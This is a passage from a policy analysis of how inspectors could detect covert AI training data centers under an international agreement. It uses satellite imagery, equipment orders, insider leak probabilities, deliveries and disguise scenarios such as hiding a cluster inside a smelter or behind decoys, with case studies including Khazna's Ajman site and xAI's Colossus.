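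A finished building may also stand idle. Fortune (2025) described two data centers in Santa Clara, California, that were empty because the city utility couldn't yet supply enough power. One developer had applied to build in 2019.

Experts can disagree about whether a data center is running even when they know exactly where it is. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) concludes from the chillers on a roof in Vineland, New Jersey, that the developer had delivered 25 MW around October 2025. It estimates that the full 50 MW was complete by January or February. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the building on March 9, 2026, found every cooling unit cold, and concluded that the data center wasn't operating. Both could be right if the developer had handed over the building but the tenant had hardly used it. The drone method seems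 sound, because SynMax found warm cooling equipment at OpenAI's site in Abilene, where two buildings were already online.

### How many chances an observer gets

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that large AI data centers take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. Some of those times were projections, and the one-year figure was xAI's target for Colossus 2. Epoch AI later estimated that site's IT power at 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead, the site would have passed 1 GW of facility power between 13 and 16 months after land clearing began.

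Free, low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, which gives an observer roughly 120 images of a one-year build and 440 of a 3.6-year build. If clouds obscure half of them, 60 and 220 remain. A government that checks the free images even once a month is therefore very unlikely to miss a new gigawatt campus entirely.

Recognizing the site as a data center requires sharp images from the 150 days before operation, and someone usually has to order them. About 50 free images are available from that period, but their ten-meter pixels are too coarse to show fans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* covers one of the world's best-known AI projects, yet in late November 2026 it still relied on a single high-resolution image taken a year earlier.

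The cooling equipment remains visible after the site starts operating, so a picture taken then can still identify the site. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much training the agreement allows.

Smaller sites are harder to pick out at every stage. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene covers about 45,000 square meters and draws about 147 MW. At the same density, a 10 MW data center would cover about 3,100 square meters, or 31 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image. An observer could see the new roof but would have to distinguish it from a great many others.

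A smaller building doesn't necessarily go up faster, though. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) timed 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the biggest often took no longer than the others. Very large sites made up 94 percent of the sample, so this is weak evidence about a 10 MW site. SynMax also found that typical build times had fallen by five months. In the fastest project, Meta put computers in fabric tents while the permanent buildings were still going up, and the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing began.

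### Ajman and Memphis

The most careful public comparison of construction images with a company's statements is one of two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists. It covers a 100 MW data center that Khazna, a Middle Eastern company, is building in Ajman. The analyst used eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025, two from Sentinel-2 and six sharper ones from Google Earth.

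Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations. Because the image was taken 18 days before the announcement, it doesn't prove the announcement false on its own. But on August 22, the eastern end of the main building was still bare foundation. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

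Khazna also pushed back the opening date. It first promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the "initial project phase". That would be 26 months after groundbreaking, within the 18 to 30 months that the Federation of American Scientists gives as normal from concept to commissioning.

Khazna was exaggerating its progress at a site it had advertised. A state with a covert site would give analysts no claim to check and no address to look up. The image from May 3, 2024, comes closest to that situation, because Khazna hadn't yet announced the project. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. The analyst knew what the site would become, but I doubt anyone could have guessed it at the time.

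The second case study uses a picture of xAI's Colossus 1 from October 19, 2025, to identify the parts of a working site. The main building appears as a big white roof, which the analyst might not have recognized without the equipment around it. Three substations are visible. In July 2024, the local utility had published a labeled picture that gave the capacities of two, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The third is about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was also 150 MW.

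That inference was broadly right, though the planned substation turned out to supply 142 MW. The utility had announced the extra 150 MW in May 2025, five months before the picture, so this wasn't a blind test. The inference also needed a labeled substation nearby for comparison.

The analyst acknowledges that cloud cover, cost and closed roofs limit the use of satellite images. Old images are easier to get than recent ones, which is one reason the analyst thinks satellite images are better for tracking construction than for watching a finished site. The method is meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would fall well below that range.

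### Are 40 percent of projects late?

Satellite monitoring of construction suggested that almost 40 percent of American data center projects risked falling behind schedule. The Financial Times reported the figure, which came from SynMax, on April 16, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The late projects would miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

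SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* explains that the company predicts a data center's opening date from when land clearing starts, when the first structure goes up, and how long earlier projects took. The company uses no permits or interviews. (Tom's Hardware describes a cross-check against permits and interviews, but the Financial Times may have added it.) For example, one data center was due to open on June 30, 2026. Its builders cleared the land in September 2025 and put up the first structure in March 2026, but the shell was still unfinished on April 23. SynMax's median estimate for the opening was April 2027.

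Shackelford was one of the late projects in the report. Tom's Hardware says that images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. Epoch AI's image from April 14 shows steel going up on three buildings. Both sources still expected the first building to start operating in 2027, and Epoch AI based its date on a state filing. OpenAI and Oracle said the work was on schedule. They may have been referring to the handover of the first building, which the developer had promised for late 2026. A tenant still has to install its equipment after that.

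The percentage depends heavily on which announcements one takes seriously. Knuhtsen and colleagues made this objection to a different claim, by the data company Sightline Climate, that half of the capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. They argue that lists of announced projects are full of speculative ones that nobody should have expected in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW due that year, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. SynMax's figures for later years have a similar weakness. Its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* found no land clearing at 79 percent of the projects due in 2027.

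The scale of SynMax's monitoring matters more for detection than the delay rate. SynMax checks more than 680 locations every week, so a government could surely do the same for a list of suspect sites. But SynMax works largely from announced projects, so its results don't show how many unannounced ones it would find.

### Counting transformers and chillers

Orders for heavy equipment could give an earlier warning than any photograph. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that big developers now order transformers and switchgear well before the buildings go up. Deliveries of large transformers are held up by one small part, for which suppliers quote three to five years. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold three to four years of future output from their main equipment lines. A developer with no equipment on order could therefore wait longer for a transformer than for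 the building, and the order would be on the manufacturer's books throughout.

Private analysts already use such orders. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article by Knuhtsen and colleagues, follows more than 550 equipment suppliers and matches them to over 6,000 facilities. An intelligence service could add customs records and stolen order books.

An order for large transformers is weak evidence of a data center, because factories, power stations and ordinary substations need them too. The total number of orders isn't much help either. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) warns that equipment markets are responding to announced plans, some of which may never produce a building.

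A state can also buy electrical equipment from domestic manufacturers. Chinese companies make it, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from one of them, Sieyuan. Foreign monitors would have little access to sales inside China.

The biggest problem with tracking equipment orders is probably that small sites don't order enough to stand out. Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. A 10 MW site would need six or seven, which a large office complex or hospital might also order. It might not need a new substation either, since Colossus 1 took 8 MW from an existing one. I expect equipment orders to help most with sites of 100 MW or more, which satellites can already see.

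### Moving into an old building

A state can skip most of the visible stages of construction, such as clearing land and raising a roof, by using an existing building. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes Colossus 1 as a converted factory. According to the tracking company Cleanview, it was running in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. Four months yields about 40 free satellite images, compared with 120 for a one-year build.

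xAI bought a warehouse of about 93,000 square meters for Colossus 2 in March 2025. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that 200 MW was running six months later. Epoch AI says the first cluster was working slightly later, on October 19, less than eight months after land clearing began beside the building.

Both conversions were conspicuous. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI's images show chillers, batteries and big arrays of fans appearing around the warehouse. Reusing a building removes the early signs of construction, which were never very specific, but leaves the later ones that identify a data center. It does shorten the warning, because a searcher who spots a large new building can order sharp pictures of the site months before the equipment arrives, but has no reason to look at a warehouse that has stood for years until the equipment appears.

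A 10 MW data center may require much less visible construction. A former factory could already have a strong enough grid connection, and half a dozen new chillers on its roof would look like a renovation. Converting an existing data center would be even harder to notice, because the cooling units, generators and substation are already in place. If the new chips needed no more power than the old servers, a photograph might show no change.

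### Finished before anyone was watching

A state could also finish building before an agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues would allow 120 days for moving chips into declared sites, which is about as long as xAI took to get Colossus 1 running after the generators arrived. A government that expected an agreement could also build during the negotiations, which might last long enough for it to start from bare ground.

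Satellite images of a data center's construction stay in the archive even if the building is finished before anyone looks for it. Epoch AI's catalog is about a year old, but its entry for Horinger goes back to the land clearing in 2023 and covers the first building until it started operating in June 2025. Anyone who later suspects a building can search the archive in the same way for the foundations, the roof and the arrival of the chillers.

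The parties could also search the archives when an agreement begins. They would list every large building from the previous few years with the right equipment around it, then remove the declared sites. As far as I know, nobody has published a trial of such a search. It would work best for large sites built from scratch. The free images go back years, but sharp ones exist only where a satellite happened to take a picture or a customer ordered one. For a small site in an old building, the archive may show only an unchanged roof.

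## Do staff, deliveries and network links give a site away?

An old building converted into a data center may look unchanged from above, but the people who fitted it out, supply it and work in it know where it is. A large site could easily involve more than a thousand such people, and any of them could tell a foreign government. Trucks, parked cars and cables are much weaker clues, and a site that does all of a model's training itself hardly needs an outside data link.

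### How many people would know?

The data center developer Applied Digital is building a 430 MW campus in Louisiana called Delta Forge 1. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, expects the campus to need over 1,000 construction workers at the peak and 200 permanent staff, according to its *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*. The agency's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site* gives figures of 5,000 construction workers and at least 500 permanent jobs for Meta's much larger site in the state.

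Researchers add several hundred more people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. AI systems that write code could shrink the research teams, though Baker and colleagues expect people would still lead the organizations and maintain the buildings.

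The table below scales Delta Forge 1's figures to a covert site, at 1.5 kW per H100e, assuming that the total number of builders on a project is twice the number at its peak. A small site would still need perhaps two technicians and two guards at all hours, which takes about 20 people in shifts. The research team is the size of GPT-4's, and the size of the last group is a guess.

| Who knows | 100,000 H100e (150 MW) | 10,000 H100e (15 MW) |
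|---|---|---|
| Builders | 700 | 70 |
| Technicians and guards | 70 | 20 |
| Researchers and engineers | 300 | 300 |
| Suppliers, utility staff, officials | 100 | 50 |
| Total | about 1,200 | about 450 |

The researchers could work in another city and never learn the address, which would leave about 150 people who could lead inspectors to the smaller site.

Most of the builders wouldn't know they were working on anything secret, but they could still expose it by accident. If an electrician mentions a hall full of AI servers in a town where the register lists no data center, inspectors have a lead.

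### Why the machines need attention

Large training runs break down several times a day. The chips work in step, so when one fails, the whole run usually stops and restarts from its last saved copy, called a checkpoint. Meta's record for Llama 3 is old but unusually detailed. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 16,384 H100 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78 percent of them. (Another common figure, one hardware failure every 2.78 hours, seems to come from dividing the same period by all 466 interruptions, 47 of which Meta had planned.)

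With eight chips in a server, the Llama 3 rate works out to 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate, 2.3, for a more recent Meta run on about 32,000 chips. It also reports a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, nearly three times as often as the 2.3 rate would predict, so larger clusters may fail more often per server.

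Restarting on the same hardware resolves some interruptions without anyone replacing a part. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which this solved 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance and another, of 256 chips, in which it solved 73 percent. A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers, so at Meta's newer rate it would have about 2.9 interruptions a day. If restarts solved between 22.7 and 73 percent of them, between 5 and 16 a week would need another fix, sometimes only to software.

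*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2 to 5 percent of IBM's hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to whole servers, the same site would lose 25 to 63 of them a month, which is close to the earlier estimate. Vendor repairs are a risk for a covert site because they bring in outsiders or send parts back to a manufacturer that may track serial numbers.

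However, the operator can leave a broken server switched off and use a spare. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve and hardware trouble almost every week. Automation handles most of the switching. Llama 3's training needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips that spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

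At IBM's failure rates, a site that never repaired anything would lose 6 to 14 percent of its servers in three months and 21 to 46 percent in a year. A covert site could therefore finish a short run without receiving any spare parts. A site with 10,000 H100e would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, so it would need repairs.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each of n people has the same chance p of revealing the site in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance of at least one leak that year is:

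P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody appears to have measured p for data center staff, so the table tries three values.

| People who know | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 450 | 4.4% | 36% | 99% |
| 1,200 | 11% | 70% | over 99.9% |

The risk also grows over time. With 450 people and a p of 1 in 1,000, it rises from 36 percent in one year to 59 percent in two. To keep the yearly risk at 10 percent, by the same formula, a state would have to hold p to about 1 in 11,000 with 1,200 people, but only about 1 in 1,400 with 150.

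Both assumptions are doubtful, especially in a closed state. People don't pose equal risks. The spies in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, were mostly ideologically motivated, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Uneven risks barely change the result if the average stays the same, but a state can lower the average by screening out the people most likely to talk. Screening is harder when talent is scarce, as it was for the Manhattan Project, which couldn't be choosy about whom it hired.

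Surveillance also lowers p. After Edward Snowden leaked US National Security Agency documents, the agency began treating every employee as a possible threat, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. It watched staff for unusual behavior and required two people to approve sensitive decisions.

Leaks are not independent, because the same government frightens or inspires everyone at the site. Suppose discipline is equally likely to be strong, with p at 1 in 10,000, or weak, with p at 19 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 1,000. But with 1,200 people, the chance of a leak is 11 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, which averages to about 50 percent instead of the 70 percent in the table. A larger staff helps a searcher less when everyone stays silent for the same reason.

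A potential whistleblower also needs a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI companies regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors have secured, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. This could work well for staff at declared sites. A government is very unlikely to send technicians from a hidden site, but researchers who had heard about the site might be among the visitors.

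Money might persuade some people to report a site. Baker and colleagues mention that the American financial regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Someone under close surveillance would probably care more about getting their family out of the country, so an offer of asylum could matter more than a reward.

Past weapons programs suggest that insiders can give a secret project away. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material. They cite Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who claimed personal knowledge of Israel's undeclared weapons work, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. Soviet sources inside the Manhattan Project passed on many technical details. But we can't tell from these cases how often insiders expose secret projects, because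 nobody knows how many projects stayed secret.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a violator might use only a small group of people who are carefully vetted and closely watched. The arithmetic supports Scher and Thiergart's view for a site of 100,000 H100e built on undeveloped land, but Baker and colleagues' doubts seem justified for a small site in a converted building.

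Splitting a training run among many tiny sites would require more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a network of tens of thousands of small clusters, with technicians visiting each one to set it up and maintain it. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician reported the network. However, a technician might know of only a few locations, so inspectors would have to use those to trace the rest.

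### Trucks, cars and missing researchers

The computers themselves arrive in few trucks. With four eight-chip servers in each rack, 10,000 H100s fill about 310 racks. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks could provide the same capacity in about 56. At ten racks to a truck, that is 31 loads for the H100s or 6 for the GB200s, and a large warehouse may receive that many in a day. Spare parts for the repairs described above would fit in a van. A satellite analyst would have little reason to notice these deliveries, but the drivers, freight companies and customs officers would have records of them.

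The number of parked cars might help a little in identifying a data center. If a third of Delta Forge 1's permanent staff were on shift together, they would bring about 65 cars to a 430 MW campus. That is few for a site with such a large electrical supply, which might help an analyst tell it from a smelter. The small covert site in the first table would have about four people on shift, so its car park would be nearly empty. Construction crews bring far more cars, but that doesn't distinguish a data center from other building projects.

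Another approach is to track researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An intelligence service could likewise check whether people credited on past AI models had stopped publishing or left for an unknown employer. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of the eight sets of proposals they reviewed included monitoring researchers' employment.

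A stop in publishing is a weaker clue now, since AI companies already keep much of their best work unpublished. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes searching first for people and organizations likely to do forbidden work, then using interviews, intercepted messages and financial records. It also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project. These methods might show that a project exists, but inspectors would still have to find the building. According to the same paper, AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs because only the chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint.

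### Getting the data in and the model out

Training data has to enter the site, and the finished model has to be sent out if it will be used elsewhere. Neither transfer needs a large network connection. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *the llama 3 herd of models*, a summary of Meta's paper by the blogger aniketmi. At four bytes per token, that is about 62 terabytes (TB). Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 4 TB.

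The table compares these volumes with an ordinary fast fiber connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and with 25 Gbit/s, which MIRI says is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. It assumes 30 TB hard drives.

| What moves | Volume | At 1 Gbit/s | At 25 Gbit/s | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 62 TB | 5.8 days | 5.5 hours | 3 |
| Finished model | 4 TB | 9 hours | 21 minutes | 1 |
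| A large image and video collection | 1,000 TB | 93 days | 3.7 days | 34 |

Someone could carry the text in and the model out in a small bag. Even the image and video collection would fit in the trunk of a car.

The heaviest traffic is between the chips, which in the simplest form of training combine their corrections to the model after every step. For 2 trillion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 4 TB. Salpekar and colleagues give about 20 seconds for a normal step in their largest runs. If a step took that long for the 2-trillion-parameter model, two sites sharing the work would need to exchange 1,600 Gbit/s in each direction, or 64 times MIRI's 25 Gbit/s. Methods that exchange data less often can greatly reduce this, but a run on one site keeps all of this traffic within the site.

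Engineers need access to a training run while it is under way. Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded 9,582 restarts because engineers had changed the code or data, across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. The engineers could work inside the building or send their changes over a very slow link, since code takes up little space. A single-site run therefore does not technically need a high-capacity outside connection, and could operate without any if enough staff stayed on site.

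That makes cable size a poor way to find a covert site. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss signals interception but don't estimate the smallest site it could find, because concealment can suppress the signals. Intercepting staff communications might work better, since staff call home, arrange travel and complain about their shifts. A site would become more exposed if it started serving its model to outside users, because it would then exchange messages with them daily.

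### Secrets kept for business reasons

American developers often try to keep data centers secret for a while, which gives a rough test of how such secrets get out. For *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, an NBC News article, Kainz (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which hide the real developer. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that researchers in Virginia found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects.

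Delta Forge 1 is a particularly good case because its developer announced the project but withheld the location. Applied Digital (2026) reported on January 22 that it had broken ground on a 430 MW campus in "a strategic southern U.S. market". Some Louisiana officials had signed nondisclosure agreements as early as December 2024. Those who eventually signed included at least five state senators, the local tax assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal.

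Residents heard rumors toward the end of 2025, about a year after the first NDAs, but couldn't confirm them. On March 16, 2026, 53 days after the company's announcement, a local business journalist used three public clues to identify a site near the small town of Boyce (Lowe, 2026, *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana’s next big data center project?*). Applied Digital had bought 672 acres there in December, the local development authority had created a special district around the land in February, and the company was advertising for a director of site operations in nearby Alexandria. A local official confirmed that the company was working on the land.

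Nine days later, Natchitoches Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site visible from I-49* (2026) described a large white tent and freshly graded earth visible from the highway. Tax records showed the land's assessed value rising from $257,350 to about $25.3 million. Neither article connected the site to the name Delta Forge 1, but the state did in May. By then, anyone comparing the articles with the January announcement could have made a good guess that the site was Delta Forge 1.

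None of this required a satellite or, apparently, a whistleblower. Applied Digital had bought the land under its own name and told investors about the project, so it wasn't trying especially hard to hide it.

More careful developers have had mixed results. A leak to a local news outlet revealed Project Blue, an Amazon data center planned near Tucson, Arizona, even though county officials were under an NDA. In Mason County, Kentucky, officials refused Kainz's request for records, but a power company's filing showed that an unnamed customer wanted power for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load". In Saint Charles, Missouri, a developer's larger backer still had not identified itself when residents forced the developer to withdraw.

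The Texas Tribune describes Texans who investigate rumored data centers by questioning officials in grocery stores and sharing what they find in Facebook groups with thousands of members. Neighbors like these are an obstacle to secrecy in the United States. But residents of Farmington, Minnesota, didn't learn that a project was a data center until six months into the planning.

These cases probably overstate how fast secrets come out, because reporters can't write about projects they never hear of. They also come from a country with public land records, a free press and neighbors who can complain safely. A closed state could build on land it already owned, pay no property tax and transfer staff without advertising the jobs. A foreign intelligence service would first need a reason to look in the right district, and would then have to steal the equivalent records.

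## Can a data center be disguised as another kind of building?

A 10 MW cluster could probably pass for part of a working factory, and even more easily for part of an ordinary data center. A 100 MW cluster is much harder to disguise, because few other businesses use that much electricity without visibly making something. Either disguise would fool only people outside the building, so a lot depends on whether inspectors have the right to enter.

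### Hiding, disguising and multiplying

Someone who wants to deceive an image analyst can hide an object, make it look like something else, or surround it with false targets.

To hide a data center, the owner has to cover or enclose the cooling units, generators and substation that analysts look for. Some owners already do this for ordinary reasons. Amazon does it in its standard design, and some Chinese operators put substations indoors. But a cover doesn't reduce the heat, and the openings that let it out will be warm at night. Camouflage also doesn't affect the utility's records, the staff, or satellite pictures taken before the cover went up.

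Disguising a data center as another kind of building leaves the equipment visible but gives an innocent reason for it. This is more ambitious than camouflage, because a single cover story can explain the chillers, the substation and the steady electrical load together. The disguise is weak if the site lacks other things the story implies, such as raw materials, products and workers.

Decoys work by using up inspectors' time. They leave the real site as visible as before, because its heat, power use and staff don't change.

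### Inside a working factory

People most often discuss hiding a cluster inside a plant that already has heavy power and cooling. A steelworks, for example, already has a grid connection, and nobody abroad would ask why it uses so much electricity. Teague and colleagues think disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underground or under the sea, because the computers can arrive in ordinary shipments, the staff attract no attention, and there is little construction to see. They concede that such a site may be easier to detect once it is running than one on the seabed.

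The usual objection is that a data center disguised as a factory would still need floor space, heat output and deliveries that match those of a real factory of that kind.

Floor space is the easiest of these. The 56 or so GB200 racks in a 10,000 H100e cluster would fit in perhaps 200 square meters, including aisles. The size of the whole building matters more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a purpose-built data center of this capacity would be roughly 2,000 square meters, and point out that cooling towers would look odd on a building that small. A big factory is better cover than a small one, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

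Deliveries are harder to fake. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes about 14 MWh of electricity and nearly two tons of alumina, the refined ore. A smelter that draws 300 MW all year makes about 188,000 tons of metal. If everything travels in 25-ton trucks, about 40 loads of alumina arrive each day and 21 loads of metal leave. Suppose the owner switches some of the power to computers and keeps the total at 300 MW:

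| Power moved to computers | Missing truckloads a day | Drop in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2 | 3% |
| 100 MW | 20 | 33% |
| 300 MW | 60 | 100% |

An outside observer wouldn't notice two trucks a day missing from the smelter's traffic, but a month of careful counting would reveal a shortfall of twenty a day. A slump in the aluminum market would look the same, so the analyst would also need to know that the smelter's power use hadn't fallen.

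The heat would also come out in the wrong place. A smelter loses most of its heat through roof vents along its long furnace halls, while a 10 MW cluster needs six or seven chillers or equivalent cooling equipment. A thermal camera with 3.5-meter pixels might show a new warm patch where nothing in the smelting process needs cooling. This clue is weaker at a steelworks, which already has cooling towers.

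Baker and colleagues expect that disguising a data center as another facility would cost more and require more accomplices than building it openly. In a working factory, the ordinary workers could also give it away. Suppose a small site has 150 insiders, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of talking, which makes the yearly risk of exposure 14 percent. Suppose the factory adds 1,000 workers who know only that one hall is closed to them, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of mentioning it to someone who understands what it means. The yearly risk would then rise to 22 percent, which is worse for the state but hardly enough to rule out the disguise.

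The argument for disguising a data center as another kind of building is therefore fairly strong at 10 MW and weak at 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by different reasoning. They can't rule out a concealed site of either 10,000 or 100,000 H100e, but they think the larger one would be difficult to hide, and they admit that hardly anyone has studied active concealment.

### Military bases and other data centers

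A data center could be disguised as part of a military base, which doesn't have to account for its products and where guards and closed halls are normal. Its power supply would be harder to explain, because even large bases usually draw only tens of megawatts and a 100 MW cluster would need a new substation. Foreign intelligence services also photograph bases far more often than they photograph smelters.

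An ordinary data center is better cover than a military base or a factory, because an analyst would expect to see nearly all of the same things there. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. A 10 MW cluster would take up only a quarter of an average American hyperscale site.

A declared AI data center offers the same cover but has inspectors in it. They could meter its power, although a single meter leaves a wide margin for hidden work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they might also count the chips in each server room, check the identifiers on a sample, look for chips in rooms that supposedly have none, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips out of the building or into a room they have already searched.

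An owner could keep a cloud data center off the register by saying it does no AI work. An agreement could close this gap by registering every data center above some power limit, whatever its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of up to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If each team made two visits a week, 13 teams could visit nearly all of them every year. The true number is probably larger, but the task looks manageable. Persuading cloud companies to let inspectors in would be harder.

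### What decoys cost each side

Decoys matter because governments limit inspections. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. Those inspectors visited declared weapons sites rather than suspicious factories, but the number gives some idea of how many inspections rival countries will accept.

Suppose a country has one covert 10 MW site, and satellite photographs also flag 40 innocent buildings that look just like it. If inspectors visit the candidates in random order, the average number of visits needed to reach the real site is:

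(number of candidates + 1) ÷ 2

Then the state puts up 40 decoys.

| Candidates | Average visits to reach the real site | Time at 18 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| The real site and 40 innocent buildings | 21 | 14 months |
| The same, plus 40 decoys | 41 | 27 months |
| The same, after other evidence rules out 60 of the 80 false targets | 11 | 7 months |

Whether 27 months is too slow depends on the size of the run the agreement is meant to prevent. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take such a site about eight years, so inspectors would probably arrive in time to stop it, but no quota of visits could prevent a run of 10²⁴, which would take three days.

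Decoys also cost the state money. An empty shell with dummy fans is cheap, but it is cold at night, so one thermal image could rule it out. To look real in a thermal image, a decoy would have to use about as much power as the real site. At $70 per MWh, electricity for a 10 MW decoy costs about $6 million a year. Forty of them would cost about $245 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the $310 million or so that 10,000 H100s cost in 2025.

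Innocent buildings are probably a bigger problem than decoys, because they cost the state nothing. A bitcoin mine runs day and night, gives off the same kind of heat as a data center and earns money. A country with a hundred of them has a hundred false targets, and nobody could show that it had tolerated them to confuse inspectors. Repeated false suspicions would also give the government a good excuse to resist further inspections.

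Baker notes that some nuclear treaties, which faced a similar problem, reduced the number of inspections needed by limiting the number or size of certain kinds of buildings. An AI agreement could hardly limit warehouses, but it could require bitcoin mines to register, which would give inspectors a shorter list of sites to check.

### Does the story fit the evidence?

The easiest way to shorten the list is to work out what each building would look like if its owner were telling the truth about its use, and to check that against more than one kind of data.

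| Supposed use | What a real one shows | What a cluster inside would change |
|---|---|---|
| Smelter | Ore arriving, metal leaving, heat along the furnace halls | Too little traffic for the power used, heat at separate cooling units |
| Warehouse | Many trucks, little heat at night | Warm equipment all night |
| Cold store | Trucks, cooling that works hardest in summer | Nearly as much heat in winter |
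| Power station | Electricity output that matches its fuel use | Less power reaching the grid than the fuel implies |
| Ordinary data center | Chillers, generators, a substation | Often nothing visible |

Each row of the table relies on more than one image. A photograph shows that the warehouse has chillers, and a thermal image shows whether they are running at 3 a.m. The thermal image can also show whether electricity is flowing, because transformers get warmer as they carry more power. Warm transformers beside a supposedly idle factory would be a reason to investigate further.

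Adding sensors helps less when they all miss the same facilities. An AI cluster inside an ordinary data center would look ordinary in photographs, heat readings and power data, so an analyst who had checked two of these would learn almost nothing new from the third.

Inspectors can use paperwork to detect deception that sensors miss. Baker gives an example from Syria, where international inspectors concluded that the government had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. The government said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Deliveries stopped at the agency's request after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. Baker argues more generally that reporting requirements help even when states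 lie, because a lying state has to invent details that can contradict each other. If a state had to report the output of every plant drawing over 10 MW, it would need a production figure for its fake smelter that matched trade records and the number of trucks.

### Floor plans and hidden rooms

Nuclear inspectors also compare buildings with their designs. States must give the IAEA information such as the floor plans of their nuclear facilities. According to Baker, inspectors then visit during and after construction to walk through the building and measure rooms. They also study satellite images and sometimes use equipment that can detect alterations or underground rooms nearby. Baker and colleagues propose the same practice for AI data centers, to make sure nobody builds a room for undeclared chips inside them.

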